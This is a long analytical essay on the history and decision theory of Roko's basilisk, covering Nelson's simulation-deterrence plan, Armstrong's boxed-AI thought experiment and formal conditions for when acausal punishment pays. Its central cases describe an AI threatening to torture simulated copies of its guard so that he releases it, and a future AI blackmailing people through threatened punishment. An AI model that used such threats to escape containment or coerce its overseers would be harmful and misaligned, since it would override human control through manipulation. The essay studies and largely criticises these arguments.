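In August 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using the same device to protect humanity from an AI. In a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, he asked readers to imagine that in 2040 somebody builds either a friendly AI or, by accident, a rogue one. The rogue AI's only goal is to calculate something to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing equipment, which would kill everyone.

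Nelson planned to make a loud public promise in 2007. If a friendly AI was built instead of a rogue one, he would later ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it refrained, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI would find the promise on the internet and would not know whether it was the real one or the copy.

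He also made a more ambitious promise, quoted in Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). In 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best on a rogue AI, and then act as if he had made that one. This comes close to Roko's scenario, in which the AI would carry out a threat that it never made but that people might have worked out for themselves.

Nelson (2007), in *AIXI, draft 0.21*, quantified the idea. Alice can build a friendly AI, Bob will build a rogue one by mistake, and a coin toss decides which of them goes ahead. The rogue AI values taking over without regard for humans at 1 and taking over while leaving people reasonably free at 0.999, because it loses very little by leaving them free. If Alice has won and the rogue AI is only a copy, ignoring humans gets it 0. If *p* is the probability that it is a copy, ignoring humans is worth 1 − *p*, so the AI should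 spare them if *p* is above 0.001. Nelson's AI halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it, so it would still spare humanity if the hypothesis that it is a copy took almost ten bits more to describe than the alternative.

The threshold is this low because sparing people requires the rogue AI to give up only a thousandth of what it could gain. Roko's AI would demand much more, since its targets would have to give up all their spare income.

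Nelson thought the plan had only a small chance of working, but that the stakes made it worth trying. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he listed reasons an AI might be immune to it. The AI could destroy the world before it thought about simulations, its builders could have programmed it to assume that its world was real, or its goals might concern only what happens outside any simulation. Later that month, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted that Elga had described a similar approach with humans in place of AIs, and guessed that Elga would not really give in if he were in Dr. Evil's position.

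In one of the comments on Nelson's list, Michael Vassar suggested that people might be unable to commit to simulating the rogue AI after they had built a friendly one. By then there would be no rogue AI to deter. The people the promise was meant to save would exist only in the history where Bob won the toss, and running the simulation in the history where Alice won could not causally affect them. Nelson had at least made his promise before the other side had to choose, which Roko's AI could not do.

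Yudkowsky made a related objection in a 2012 comment under Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012). James Miller had suggested warning AIs that they might be in a simulation whose human operators would destroy them if they attacked humanity. Yudkowsky called this blackmail and argued that humans would have no motive to build the simulations if AIs ignored the possibility. Another reader answered that he took the simulation to be a test of whether an AI was safe to release. People would have a good reason to run such a test, because they would not yet know how the AI would behave and could still act on the result. An AI that already knows who helped to create it would have nothing similar to find out.

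### The AI in a box

In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, posted a version on LessWrong in which the AI makes the threat. Dave is guarding an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal, and he is about to leave without releasing it. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that every copy will start in the situation he was in five minutes ago and have the same experiences he has had since, and that it will torture only those who refuse to release it. Then it asks him how sure he is that he is outside the box.

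If there are *N* copies, *N* + 1 people are having this conversation, and the indifference principle gives each of them an equal chance of being Dave. The probability of being a copy is therefore *N*/(*N* + 1). With one copy that is 1/2, as it was for Dr. Evil. With 99 copies it is 99%, and with a million it is 99.9999%.

Let *T* be how bad the torture would be for Dave and *L* how bad it would be if the AI got out. If he is a copy, agreeing to release the AI releases nothing, and if he is the original, refusing brings him no torture. So:

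- refusing has an expected loss of *T* × *N*/(*N* + 1)
- agreeing has an expected loss of *L* × 1/(*N* + 1)

Agreeing looks better whenever *N* × *T* is greater than *L*. With a million copies, he should refuse only if the AI's escape would be more than a million times as bad as his own torture.

But this calculation assumes that he decides for only one of the *N* + 1 people. They all reason identically, so under a logical decision theory he should treat them as making a single choice. If he agrees, the original also agrees, and the AI certainly gets out. Agreeing then has a loss of *L*, while refusing still has an expected loss of slightly less than *T* for him personally. He should refuse if the escape would be at least as bad as his own torture, however many copies there are. The number of copies matters again if he cares about all of them, because refusing then has a loss of *N* × *T*,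 so the threat is more effective against a compassionate person than a selfish one.

Yudkowsky replied that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so will never find himself in one. His point was that an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he will press reset, so it has no reason to make the threat or carry it out. He did not mean that he could press the button in time to save the copies. As Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion, the AI could have simulated him and tortured the copies before he answered.

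Yudkowsky is presenting himself as what Parfit called a threat-ignorer. Parfit's islanders could see each other's dispositions by assumption, but here the threat itself provides the transparency, because an AI that cannot predict Dave cannot copy him accurately either. This is a good reply to an AI that models people well. It offers less protection against one that wrongly believes it does, or one that has to run a copy of Dave just to find out what he would say. Nor does it help anyone who would in fact give in. (Dai also asked why anyone would go to the trouble of verifying an opponent's commitment if they would be better off without it.)

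### Punishing a copy later, or copying the moment of choice

An AI could use simulated copies in two different ways against someone who lived before it. The simpler way is to find out who failed to help, make copies of them and hurt the copies. Each copy's experience begins with punishment for a decision already made. Someone who is still deciding whether to help can be sure she is not such a copy, because nobody is punishing her. The threat therefore gives her a reason to help only if she cares what happens to the copy.

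Elga and Armstrong describe a different threat, in which the copy relives the moment of choice. To make this threat in Roko's scenario, the AI would have to recreate the moment when the target was wondering whether to help. The copy would have her memories and see what she saw, and the AI would punish it only if it decided not to help. Even if she did not care about copies, she might still have a selfish reason to comply, since she could be the copy who is about to suffer.

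For an AI that already exists, simulating a person's decision about whether to help is no more useful than punishing a copy later. Suppose the AI runs a million copies of a woman who made that decision decades ago. If the copies decide to help, they give simulated money to a simulated project, which adds nothing to what the real woman gave. The AI would not learn anything by watching either, because perfect copies decide as she did.

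The Philosophy Defense Force and the boxed AI can still gain from setting up copies, because Dr. Evil and Dave have not decided yet. Once the target has refused, they would gain no more from carrying out the torture than Schelling's threateners did from carrying out their threats. Roko's AI would be too late even to set up the copies, because its target would already have decided, unless it follows a decision theory that counts the effect of the target's predictions about what it would do. It would need the same kind of theory to justify punishing a copy later, so copying the moment of choice gives the target more to fear but gives the AI no further reason to punish.

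The target is also less sure of her situation than Dr. Evil, because nobody trustworthy has told her that the copies exist. Let *s* be the probability that the AI will exist and will run *N* copies of this moment. If the number of copies does not affect how likely she thinks that future is, her probability of being a copy is *s* × *N*/(*N* + 1), which is never higher than *s*. If *s* is one in a thousand, her chance of being a copy is less than one in a thousand even with a million copies.

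Some philosophers prefer a rule that gives more weight to possible worlds containing more people in one's situation. Under that rule, her probability of being a copy is *sN*/(*sN* + 1), or about 99.9% with the same figures. Elga's principle doesn't settle which rule is correct, because it applies only to people in the same world. How frightening the threat seems therefore depends largely on a dispute about probability that is unrelated to the AI's motives.

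### Would the copy be her?

The target may reasonably ask why she should worry more about the AI later punishing a copy of her than about it punishing anyone else. On some views of personal identity, a person survives wherever her memories and character continue, so a good enough copy would be part of her own future. On other views, she survives only as long as a particular body or brain does, so the copy would be a different person who wrongly remembers being her.

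The view that she would be the copy runs into trouble if there are many copies, because a million copies are a million different people and cannot all be identical to her. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that psychological continuity matters in survival, rather than identity, and she could have that continuity with each copy. If she agrees with him, she has a reason to fear for the copies much like her reason to fear for herself. If she thinks the copies are strangers, she may still pity them, but then the AI gains nothing by making them resemble her and could just as well threaten to torture anyone.

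Copying the moment of choice avoids this dispute. Dr. Evil only has to admit that he may be the duplicate, who was never Dr. Evil but is still about to be tortured. He does not have to believe that the duplicate's pain would be his if he were the original. He can still refuse if he cares more about his plans than about his own pain, as could a person who would rather suffer than help build an AI that tortures people.

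Both designs require the AI to rebuild someone who may have died long before. Several readers of Armstrong's post doubted that an AI could copy Dave from a conversation on a text terminal. A later AI might have a person's emails, photographs and DNA, but many different minds could have left the same records. If the records left just 100 yes-or-no facts about the person's brain undecided, 2^100 possible people, or about 10^30, would fit them, and the true number must be far larger. The AI could choose one and punish somebody rather like the original, or it could simulate many and mostly punish people who had never lived.

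A rough likeness would weaken the case that the copy is her. It would weaken the argument from a copied moment of choice even more, because Elga's principle counts only copies whose experiences are indistinguishable from hers, down to what she can see from her chair. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 matching copies, and the odds that she is a copy would barely change. But a million random picks from 10^30 candidates would almost certainly miss her. Bostrom's argument needs only experiences of the same general kind, so someone who reasons as he does could worry about much cruder copies.

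### Simulations that reward refusal

Elga admitted he was not entirely comfortable with telling Dr. Evil to surrender. If the indifference principle is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each with experiences matching his own and each to be tortured if it surrendered. When the Force's message arrived, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse. The Force could have prevented this by making thousands of brains that would suffer for refusing, and Dr. Evil could have responded by making millions. Elga did not like the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race".

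Suppose *N* copies will suffer if they refuse and *M* copies will suffer equally if they comply. Someone who cannot tell which of the *N* + *M* + 1 people she is has an *N*/(*N* + *M* + 1) chance of suffering if she refuses and an *M*/(*N* + *M* + 1) chance if she complies. If *M* is at least as large as *N*, the threat gives her no reason to comply.

Copies that receive a reward for refusing can have the same effect. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that Dave commit to asking a future friendly AI for an enormous number of simulations of this moment, in which every copy that refuses gets a surprise party and then a blissful life. A computer in a box could run far fewer copies than an AI with the resources of a galaxy. Nelson had noticed that a rogue AI might defend itself in a similar way. If it used something like evidential decision theory, it might make many copies of itself to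 lower the odds that it was the one in the humans' simulation.

For a person living before any of these AIs exist, *N* and *M* are both guesses. Vassar made this point about Nelson's rogue AI, which might conclude it was more likely to be in some other kind of simulation than in one that rewards good behaviour. A person thinking about Roko's AI can likewise imagine simulators who punish people for helping, or rival AIs with opposite demands. Unless she has evidence about which kind of simulation will be more common, she cannot use the possibility that she is in one to decide whether to help.

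Dave's future friendly AI would also be acting too late to influence him, since he would have decided long before whether to press the button. But it might think millions of happy lives were worth creating for their own sake. An AI with the same values would not have that reason to create millions of copies in torment.

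## July 2010: Roko's argument step by step

Roko posted his argument on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He had described the burden in another post the day before. Someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on how AI turns out will want to give everything she can to the cause, and may then feel guilty about neglecting the people close to her. According to *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a website that is scathing about LessWrong, some donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

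Roko was an intern at the institute, and the idea was only partly his. RationalWiki traces "acausal blackmail" to Stuart Armstrong's March 2010 LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). By July, people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk.

Yudkowsky soon deleted Roko's post, but the editors of both LessWrong's article on the subject and RationalWiki's quote from its central paragraph. With their summaries of the rest, the argument comes to five premises:

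1. If very powerful AI turns out well, the result will be so good that it is worth making it likelier and bringing it about sooner.
2. A benevolent AI would agree, so it would want people in its past to have done more to create it.
3. Some of those people knew what was at stake and gave less than they could have.
4. They would have given more if they had expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
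5. An AI with an acausal decision theory takes into account how people respond to their predictions of it, so it would adopt a policy of punishing those who held back.

Roko called this conclusion an "ominous possibility" and wrote only that an AI pursuing humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might behave this way if it made decisions acausally. A few months later, he put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500.

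### What the AI would gain from people's help

In the passage LessWrong's editors quote, donations go towards reducing existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, and so raise the chance that AI turns out well. In both articles' summaries, help also makes the AI arrive sooner. According to RationalWiki, this matters because the AI could have saved the more than 150,000 people who die every day.

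The difference affects what the AI has to care about. If help only makes its existence more likely, an AI that already exists gains nothing from that higher chance, so to value the help it would have to care about histories in which nobody built it. If help makes it arrive sooner, it only has to care about the people in its own history who died before it arrived.

At 150,000 deaths a day, an AI that arrives one minute earlier saves about 104 lives. Suppose that each person who gives in to the threat brings the AI's arrival forward by a minute, and that the AI considers tormenting one person as bad as ten deaths. If *c* is the share of targets who comply, the policy saves 104*c* lives per target and does harm equal to 10(1 − *c*) deaths. The policy does more good than harm if *c* is above about 9%. If the AI considers the torment as bad as 1,000 deaths, *c* must be above about 91%.

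The figures are invented, but they show how Roko could expect a benevolent AI to be so cruel. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust and called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian".

In this calculation, the policy's benefits include all the help that people gave because they foresaw the punishment. An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would leave that help out, because punishing people later does not cause the help they gave earlier.

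### Whom the AI would punish

Roko thought the AI would leave most people alone. People who were ignoring existential risks in 2010 might enjoy a world of plenty, but that world would be a living hell for many of those already trying to reduce the risks.

Roko's argument implies that the AI has more reason to punish people who have thought about it, which seems perverse. Someone who has never thought about such an AI cannot respond to its threat, so the AI would gain nothing from a policy of punishing her. Someone who has thought about it might respond, and if she has started giving more out of fear, the threat evidently works on her and the AI has more reason to make it. Roko noticed this and called it nasty. He also thought that people who had considered his argument were in particular danger, because they had a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in their heads. Some readers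 complained that he had put them at risk by telling them, although LessWrong's editors report that most commenters rejected the argument.

In Roko's argument, the AI would punish people who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. If it punished them all equally, someone who could not bring herself to give everything would have no reason to raise her giving from 10% to 50%.

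Elsewhere in the paragraph, Roko suggested that the AI might punish the less generous half of the people working to reduce these risks. If it ranked people against each other, it would still punish the same half even if everyone doubled their donations. A donor would not know how much she had to give to be safe, so the threat would lack the promise to spare those who comply, which Schelling thought it needed.

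Roko feared the AI would expect people to give away all their disposable income, but he did not ask his readers to do so. The "trick" in his title was a cheap way to meet that standard. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. Roko proposed buying a ticket and firmly committing to donate any winnings to AI research, which he thought would fulfil the buyer's side of the bargain. When a reader asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

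The AI seems to have little reason to accept the ticket. Suppose it costs $2 and has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning $100 million. Averaged over all the branches, the ticket brings in $1 for AI research, less than the $2 the buyer could have donated directly. An AI that wanted as much help as possible would have no reason to treat the ticket as equal to a person's entire disposable income.

Simulated copies are less prominent in the surviving extracts of Roko's post than in later accounts of the basilisk. Roko wrote about what the future would be like for people alive in 2010, which suggests that the AI might punish them in person. In RationalWiki's summary, the AI might simulate people to predict their behaviour, then punish the simulations to influence the originals. But RationalWiki notes that Roko did not use Armstrong's argument that you might already be the simulation.

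If the AI punished people who were still alive, the questions of whether it could reconstruct them and whether a copy would really be them would not arise. But it would have no more reason to punish the living than to punish simulations of the dead, because the living can't undo a past refusal to help any more than the dead can.

### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's article restates the argument using two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and is certain that Bob will exist one day. Each knows the source code that determines the other's actions. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not.

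Alice can read Bob's program before anyone runs it, so she sees his threat to harm her if she leaves him nothing. In the earlier three-outcome game illustrating Schelling's account of threats, complying was worth −2 to the target and being punished was worth −10. With those payoffs, Alice leaves the money, and Bob has influenced her before he exists.

Alice would leave the money even under CDT, because leaving it causes Bob to treat her well later, just as paying for a parcel in advance causes the seller to send it. Only Bob needs an unusual decision theory, because Alice has already made her decision by the time he acts.

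Suppose Bob follows CDT. He finds out whether Alice left the money and treats her choice as fixed. Punishing her would be worth −1 to him and doing nothing would be worth 0, so he does nothing. He would not reward her either, because that would also use resources for no benefit. Alice can see this in his source code, so she leaves him nothing.

A Bob who follows TDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) takes into account that Alice has, in effect, a copy of his program in her head, and that the copy gives the same result as the program he runs himself. If he punishes refusals, she foresees this and pays, and he gets 5. If he lets refusals go, she foresees that and refuses, and he gets 0. So as long as Alice gives in to the threats she foresees, he does better with a policy of punishing refusals, and he never has to carry out the punishment.

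LessWrong's editors compare Alice and Bob to two copies of the same program playing the prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is loose, because two copies have to make the same choice, while Alice has her own program, which only includes a model of Bob's. Bob's decision determines what she expects him to do, but not how she responds. A different Alice might read the same code and refuse to pay.

This Bob also rewards Alice for paying, whereas RationalWiki's editors note that Roko's post did not suggest rewards. A Bob who only offered rewards could influence her in much the same way. But if she can predict him perfectly and always gives in, a threat uses fewer of his resources, because he has to provide a reward whenever the offer works but has to punish her only when the threat fails. This advantage shrinks as her predictions get worse and he has to punish more often.

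### From Alice to a human being

The assumption that Alice knows Bob's source code is the hardest to apply to Roko's scenario. The AI had not been written in 2010, so nobody could read its program. A person could only guess how it would behave from general ideas about what a benevolent AI might want and how it might reason. Her guess might be wrong, but the bigger problem for the AI is that she would probably make the same guess whether or not it was going to punish her.

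Let *x* be the probability that she expects punishment if the AI really would punish her, and *y* the probability that she expects it if the AI would not. Suppose she helps whenever she expects punishment. With the payoffs from the three-outcome game:

- an AI that punishes refusals gets 5*x* − (1 − *x*) on average
- an AI that lets refusals go gets 5*y*

Punishing is therefore the better policy only if *x* − *y* is greater than (1 − *x*)/5. In Alice's case, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the condition is met. If a person's guess has nothing to do with what the AI will do, *x* and *y* are equal, and punishing is never the better policy, because the AI would get no extra help and would have to punish everyone who guessed that it was harmless.

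An imperfect guess can be enough. If there is a 30% chance that she expects punishment from a harmless AI, punishing becomes worthwhile once the chance that she expects it from a real punisher exceeds about 42%. But she would still have to be noticeably better than chance at telling the two apart, decades before either existed. Thinking harder about the scenario might frighten her more without making her any better at telling them apart, in which case *x* and *y* would rise together and the AI would gain nothing from being a punisher.

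Alice is also certain that Bob will exist whatever she does. The person Roko's argument targets isn't certain that the AI will exist, and her help is meant to affect whether and when it does. If she gives something but less than the AI demands, she makes it more likely that an AI will exist to punish her.

One person's help may not be worth much to the AI. RationalWiki summarises an argument by the science fiction writer Charles Stross that if a powerful AI develops by repeatedly improving a much simpler one, people alive now will influence it only very indirectly. He compared holding them responsible to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee what her descendants would do. Stross was discussing blame, but his point also affects the AI's incentive to punish. If one person's help hardly changes when the AI arrives, the AI has less to gain from threatening that person,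 and the punishment would do just as much harm.

### Could the AI have precommitted?

Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punish people. It could not have precommitted in the ordinary sense, because it did not yet exist when Roko's readers were deciding how much to donate.

The AI could do something similar later. Before it looked up who had helped, it could alter its own program so that it would have to punish those who had not. This would stop it from changing its mind when it saw the records, but people would already have made their choices, so the change could have influenced them only if they had foreseen it. The AI would also have a good idea of what the records showed, because it would already know that very few people give away all their disposable income.

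Some writers use "precommitment" more loosely, for any policy that an agent reliably follows. RationalWiki describes TDT as a firm precommitment to a plan, which any faithful simulation of the agent would also follow. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an older version of LessWrong's article, says that some decision theories can carry out acausal threats through the same "precommitment methods" that make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. The later version says only "methods", which is better because the agents don't have to make a commitment in either case and just do what their decision theory recommends.

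An ordinary commitment, like the stake in the three-outcome game, is visible to the target and gives the threatener a reason to punish a refusal. The looser usage makes both features easy to overlook. An AI that merely has a policy has shown its targets nothing and has no stake to lose, so any reason it has to punish someone who refused must come from its decision theory.

### What Roko concluded

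Roko opposed building an AI like this. In the comments on his post, he proposed replacing CEV with a goal that would not let the AI use "negative incentives" against people who were reducing existential risks. One reader objected that threats of torture were more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute than to bring in donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob. LessWrong's editors summarise his conclusion more strongly, as a case against ever building a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian and pursues CEV.

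Yudkowsky thought the argument was wrong but worried that some variant of it might work. He replied angrily, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018) dates the reply to 24 July. RationalWiki reports that he deleted the post and all the discussion within four hours. He also banned the topic from LessWrong. The ban lasted until October 2015 and made the argument far better known than it would have been otherwise.

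It also helped spread a mistaken account of Roko's purpose. For several years, LessWrong's users could not explain the argument on their own site, and RationalWiki was the main source on it. RationalWiki's editors took the argument as a reason to support the development of AI, and many people still think Roko was trying to frighten readers into donating. But RationalWiki's article also quotes his proposal to replace CEV, which would make no sense if he were trying to raise money for an AI that would pursue CEV.

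Roko argued that people who expected such an AI would have a reason to give more, and he offered them a way to satisfy it. His argument is therefore easy to mistake for an appeal to give, but he meant it as a warning, because he thought this incentive was what was wrong with the AI.

Roko's reaction is also evidence against his premise that people who expect punishment will help. He took the threat seriously and responded by trying to stop anyone from building the AI. An AI deciding whether to adopt the policy would have to count people like him as well as the frightened donors. If each opponent delayed the AI by as much as each donor brought it forward, the threat would make it arrive sooner only if donors outnumbered opponents.

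## 2010 to 2014: What would the AI gain by punishing afterwards?

The readers who rejected Roko's argument in 2010 objected that once the AI exists, it can no longer change who helped to create it. Torturing those who did not help would use up resources without bringing the AI into existence any sooner. According to LessWrong, the commenters thought an AI in this position would by default see the torture as a waste.

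The objection applies to a benevolent AI and to one that is indifferent to people. It applies however badly the AI needed help, because the amount of help it received is now fixed. It also applies at any time, since an AI that meant to punish someone could wait a day or a thousand years without making anything worse by its own standards. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* lists deterrence, rehabilitation and enforcing cooperation as the usual reasons for punishing people. None of them seems to apply to people who made their decision long ago, so the AI would appear to be acting only out of revenge.

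On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk. He did not think it settled the question, because it relies on causal decision theory (CDT), which he rejects.

### The same objection applied to a copy

Suppose again that a player faces an exact copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma, but the copy moved yesterday and sealed her move in an envelope. Today's player cannot change that move, and whatever it is, she gets more by defecting. Cooperating would lose her money and come too late to affect the copy, which is the same objection made to punishing afterwards. But the copy reasoned the same way yesterday, so both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $10 each by cooperating.

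Yudkowsky pointed out that most arguments for cooperating with the copy are implicitly arguments against the obvious objection to the basilisk, that the punishment would come too late to change anything. Someone who would cooperate with the copy can't dismiss the punishment for that reason alone, and has to find some other difference between the two cases. A follower of CDT doesn't have this problem, because she would defect against the copy and would not punish anyone afterwards either.

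The AI's situation differs from that of the player with the envelope. The person and the AI are not copies of each other, and an AI that punishes someone has already failed to get her help. The AI can also look up what the person did, whereas the player has not seen her copy's move.

None of this rules out an AI following a policy of punishing. As LessWrong notes, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise after doing so stops benefiting it can also commit to carrying out a threat that leaves it worse off. But the AI would still need a reason to adopt such a policy.

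### When a policy of punishing pays

The comparison made earlier for Alice and Bob is a special case of a more general condition, which is this report's own formalisation. It has four quantities:

- *B* is the value to the AI of one person's help.
- *c* is the cost to the AI of punishing one person.
- *hP* is the chance that the person helps if the AI's real policy is to punish those who refuse.
- *hN* is the chance that she helps if its real policy is to leave them alone.

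An AI that punishes gets *hP* × *B* on average from each person, minus (1 − *hP*) × *c* for punishing her if she refuses. An AI that leaves people alone gets *hN* × *B*. So the policy of punishing pays only if

(*hP* − *hN*) × *B* > (1 − *hP*) × *c*

The left side is the extra help the policy brings in, and the right side is what the AI loses by carrying it out. In the three cases below, the AI gains 100 if a person helps and loses 1 if it punishes her.

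| *hP* | *hN* | Extra help | Cost of punishing | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.899 | No |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.88 | No |

In the top row, the policy persuades only two people in a hundred, but the AI gains more from their help than it loses by punishing the 88 who refuse. In the middle row, it persuades one in a thousand, which is too few to make up for the punishments. If 10% of people would help anyway, the policy has to raise that to about 10.9% to break even.

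The bottom row matters most for Roko's argument. As many people help as in the top row, and the punishing AI averages 11.12 per person in both. But in the bottom row a harmless AI would have received 12, because people would have been just as frightened of it. If people would be equally afraid whether or not the AI punishes, their fear gives it no reason to punish anyone.

This is easy to miss because only *hP* seems to be visible. Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares about being punished. The nightmares are evidence that the idea can frighten people, and perhaps that it could make some of them donate, but not that the person would have had fewer nightmares if the future AI were not going to punish anyone.

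A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, makes this mistake. It treats the fact that the idea disturbs many people as a sign that punishing would benefit a future AI. The relevant number is how many of those people would be less disturbed if the AI were harmless.

The original objection also fits this condition. An AI that follows CDT treats the person's choice as fixed, so it treats *hP* and *hN* as equal. The left side is then zero, and the AI can only lose by punishing. An AI with a logical decision theory may count a difference between *hP* and *hN*, but only if one exists.

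### Why the AI would rather bluff

Yudkowsky made the core of this argument in July 2010, in his angry comment on Roko's post. He told Roko not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only that could give them a motive to carry out the threat. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and he was not sure that he knew it himself.

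Yudkowsky's point is that vague thoughts about a punishing AI leave *hP* equal to *hN*, because those thoughts are the same whether or not the AI will punish anyone. The two can differ only if a person knows the AI well enough to respond to its actual policy. The warning sounds superstitious, but it doesn't assume that the AI can hear people thinking about it.

In his 2014 statement, Yudkowsky argued that the AI would much prefer to have people who do not know it that well believe in the threat, without spending anything on carrying it out. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other that she will cooperate only if he does, and then defecting after he has cooperated. In Roko's scenario, defecting would mean torturing nobody.

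An AI cannot bluff someone who can read its program. If Bob plans to frighten Alice and then not punish her, she sees that plan in his program and leaves him no money. But Roko was worried about people who cannot read the program, and a bluff works on them.

Whether the AI gains by punishing depends on how good people are at spotting a bluff. Suppose that everyone starts out believing in the threat, and that 12% of people help if they believe in it and 10% if they do not. If the AI is bluffing, each person has a chance *a* of finding out. Then *hP* is 0.12 and *hN* is 0.12 − 0.02*a*. With *B* at 100 and *c* at 1, punishing gains the AI 2*a* in extra help and loses it 0.88, so the AI does better by punishing than by bluffing only if *a* is above 44%.

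Yudkowsky also suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could remove a hostile AI's motive by cancelling out the impact of anyone who had acted because of a genuine threat. For example, if a frightened programmer had brought the hostile AI's arrival forward by a month, the friendly AI might try to set it back by a month. The programmer's help would then be worth nothing to the hostile AI, so *B* would be zero. This could work only where the friendly AI can interfere, and it wouldn't protect anyone against Roko's AI, which is supposed to be the friendly one.

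### What the target would have to know

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that, as far as he understood the situation, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to. Besides knowing that the AI follows some logical decision theory, a person would have to be able to tell whether it would punish, bluff, or decide that people like them were not worth threatening.

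The AI would also have to know how she reached her conclusion. A superintelligence might learn a great deal about her from the records she left, but that would not make the threat more effective if she had only been guessing. The better it reconstructed her thoughts, the more clearly it would see that she would have guessed the same about a harmless AI.

Two AIs in a prisoner's dilemma might be able to meet this requirement. They could study each other in detail, and each would want the other to understand it, because both gain if they can cooperate with confidence. The target of a threat has no such motive. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to that much effort to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats. A person who doesn't make that effort may still fear punishment, but the AI has no reason to carry it out.

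This is a better objection than the one about wasted resources, because it still applies if CDT is wrong. But it depends on how much detail is needed, which Yudkowsky did not try to work out. He also said he knew of other obstacles but was keeping them to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw, so nobody can check them.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests a way around the problem. An AI and the people who might create it could both ask whether punishing would benefit the AI. If the argument for punishing is simple enough for both to follow, a person would only have to reach the same answer as the AI for the same reasons, as two people do when they add up the same column of figures. She would not have to read the AI's program.

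This calculation may have more than one answer. If people expect punishment only from an AI that would really punish, the AI may gain by punishing. If they expect it from every AI, or from none, it gains nothing. The post concedes that the answer "no" might be self-confirming, just as "yes" would be. A person who has worked through the simple argument therefore still does not know which answer the AI will reach. The AI will also have considered many things she left out, including how little she knew about it.

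*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends taking both boxes in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, makes a similar demand of people who use the problem to argue against evidential decision theory (EDT). It asks them to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the probabilities that the problem requires. Anyone who thinks Roko's AI has a reason to punish faces the same challenge over *hP* and *hN*. Their challenge is harder to meet because Newcomb's predictor has a record of correct forecasts, whereas nobody has forecast what a superintelligence would do and then found out whether they were right.

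### How much the help is worth

The figures of 100 and 1 were only an illustration. If *B* is large enough compared with *c*, a much smaller difference between *hP* and *hN* would suffice.

Suppose an AI cares only about its own projects and can use all the resources of a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Suppose also that one person's help would have raised its chance of existing by one in a billion, and that *hP* and *hN* are 0.12 and 0.10. Judged in advance, the policy of punishing benefits the AI if each punishment uses less than about 23 trillionths of its resources, which is the output of more than two stars. Simulating one person would surely need far less.

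So the resources do not seem to be much of an obstacle. Yudkowsky objected in 2014 that the AI would be using resources "at no gain to itself", and the important part of that objection is the lack of gain. If the AI gains nothing by punishing, using even a trivial amount of resources to do it is a bad idea.

A benevolent AI has more at stake if it counts the good lives that, Bostrom argues, are lost with each year of delay. Suppose that one person's help would have saved a trillion such lives, and that tormenting her is as bad as ten deaths. If 10% of people help anyway, the policy of punishing would have to raise that share by only about one person in 100 billion to be worthwhile. With stakes like these, even a very faint connection between the AI's policy and people's behaviour could give it a reason to punish, so Yudkowsky would need to show more than that people know very little about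 the AI.

But if the AI takes such faint effects seriously, it has to take all of them seriously, and some count against punishing. People who foresee a cruel AI may try to stop anyone from building it, as Roko did. If the policy creates slightly more opposition than support, *hP* is lower than *hN*, and a larger *B* makes the policy worse. With no evidence about which effect is stronger, the AI's best estimate of the difference might well be zero. (How people respond to the threat in practice is a separate matter, for which there is some evidence.)

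*B* may also be smaller than it looks. RationalWiki points out that an AI that could simulate dead people to punish them could also recreate the people who died before it arrived. Their deaths would then matter much less, and so would the delay. A defender of Roko's argument could reply that the AI might have good enough records to recreate some people but not others, or that it would still regret the suffering it came too late to prevent. She could also point to the future lives in Bostrom's argument, which the AI cannot recover by copying the dead. But she cannot count every past death as a permanent loss while assuming that the AI can bring back anyone it wants to punish.

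If safety matters more than speed, as Bostrom concluded, *B* could even be negative, because a frightened person who rushes to build the AI may make the project more likely to go wrong.

### What the punishment costs a benevolent AI

For an AI that cares about people, most of *c* is the suffering of the person it punishes. The computing power matters too, because by Bostrom's reasoning, the AI could have used the same machines to simulate a year of happiness for each year of torment.

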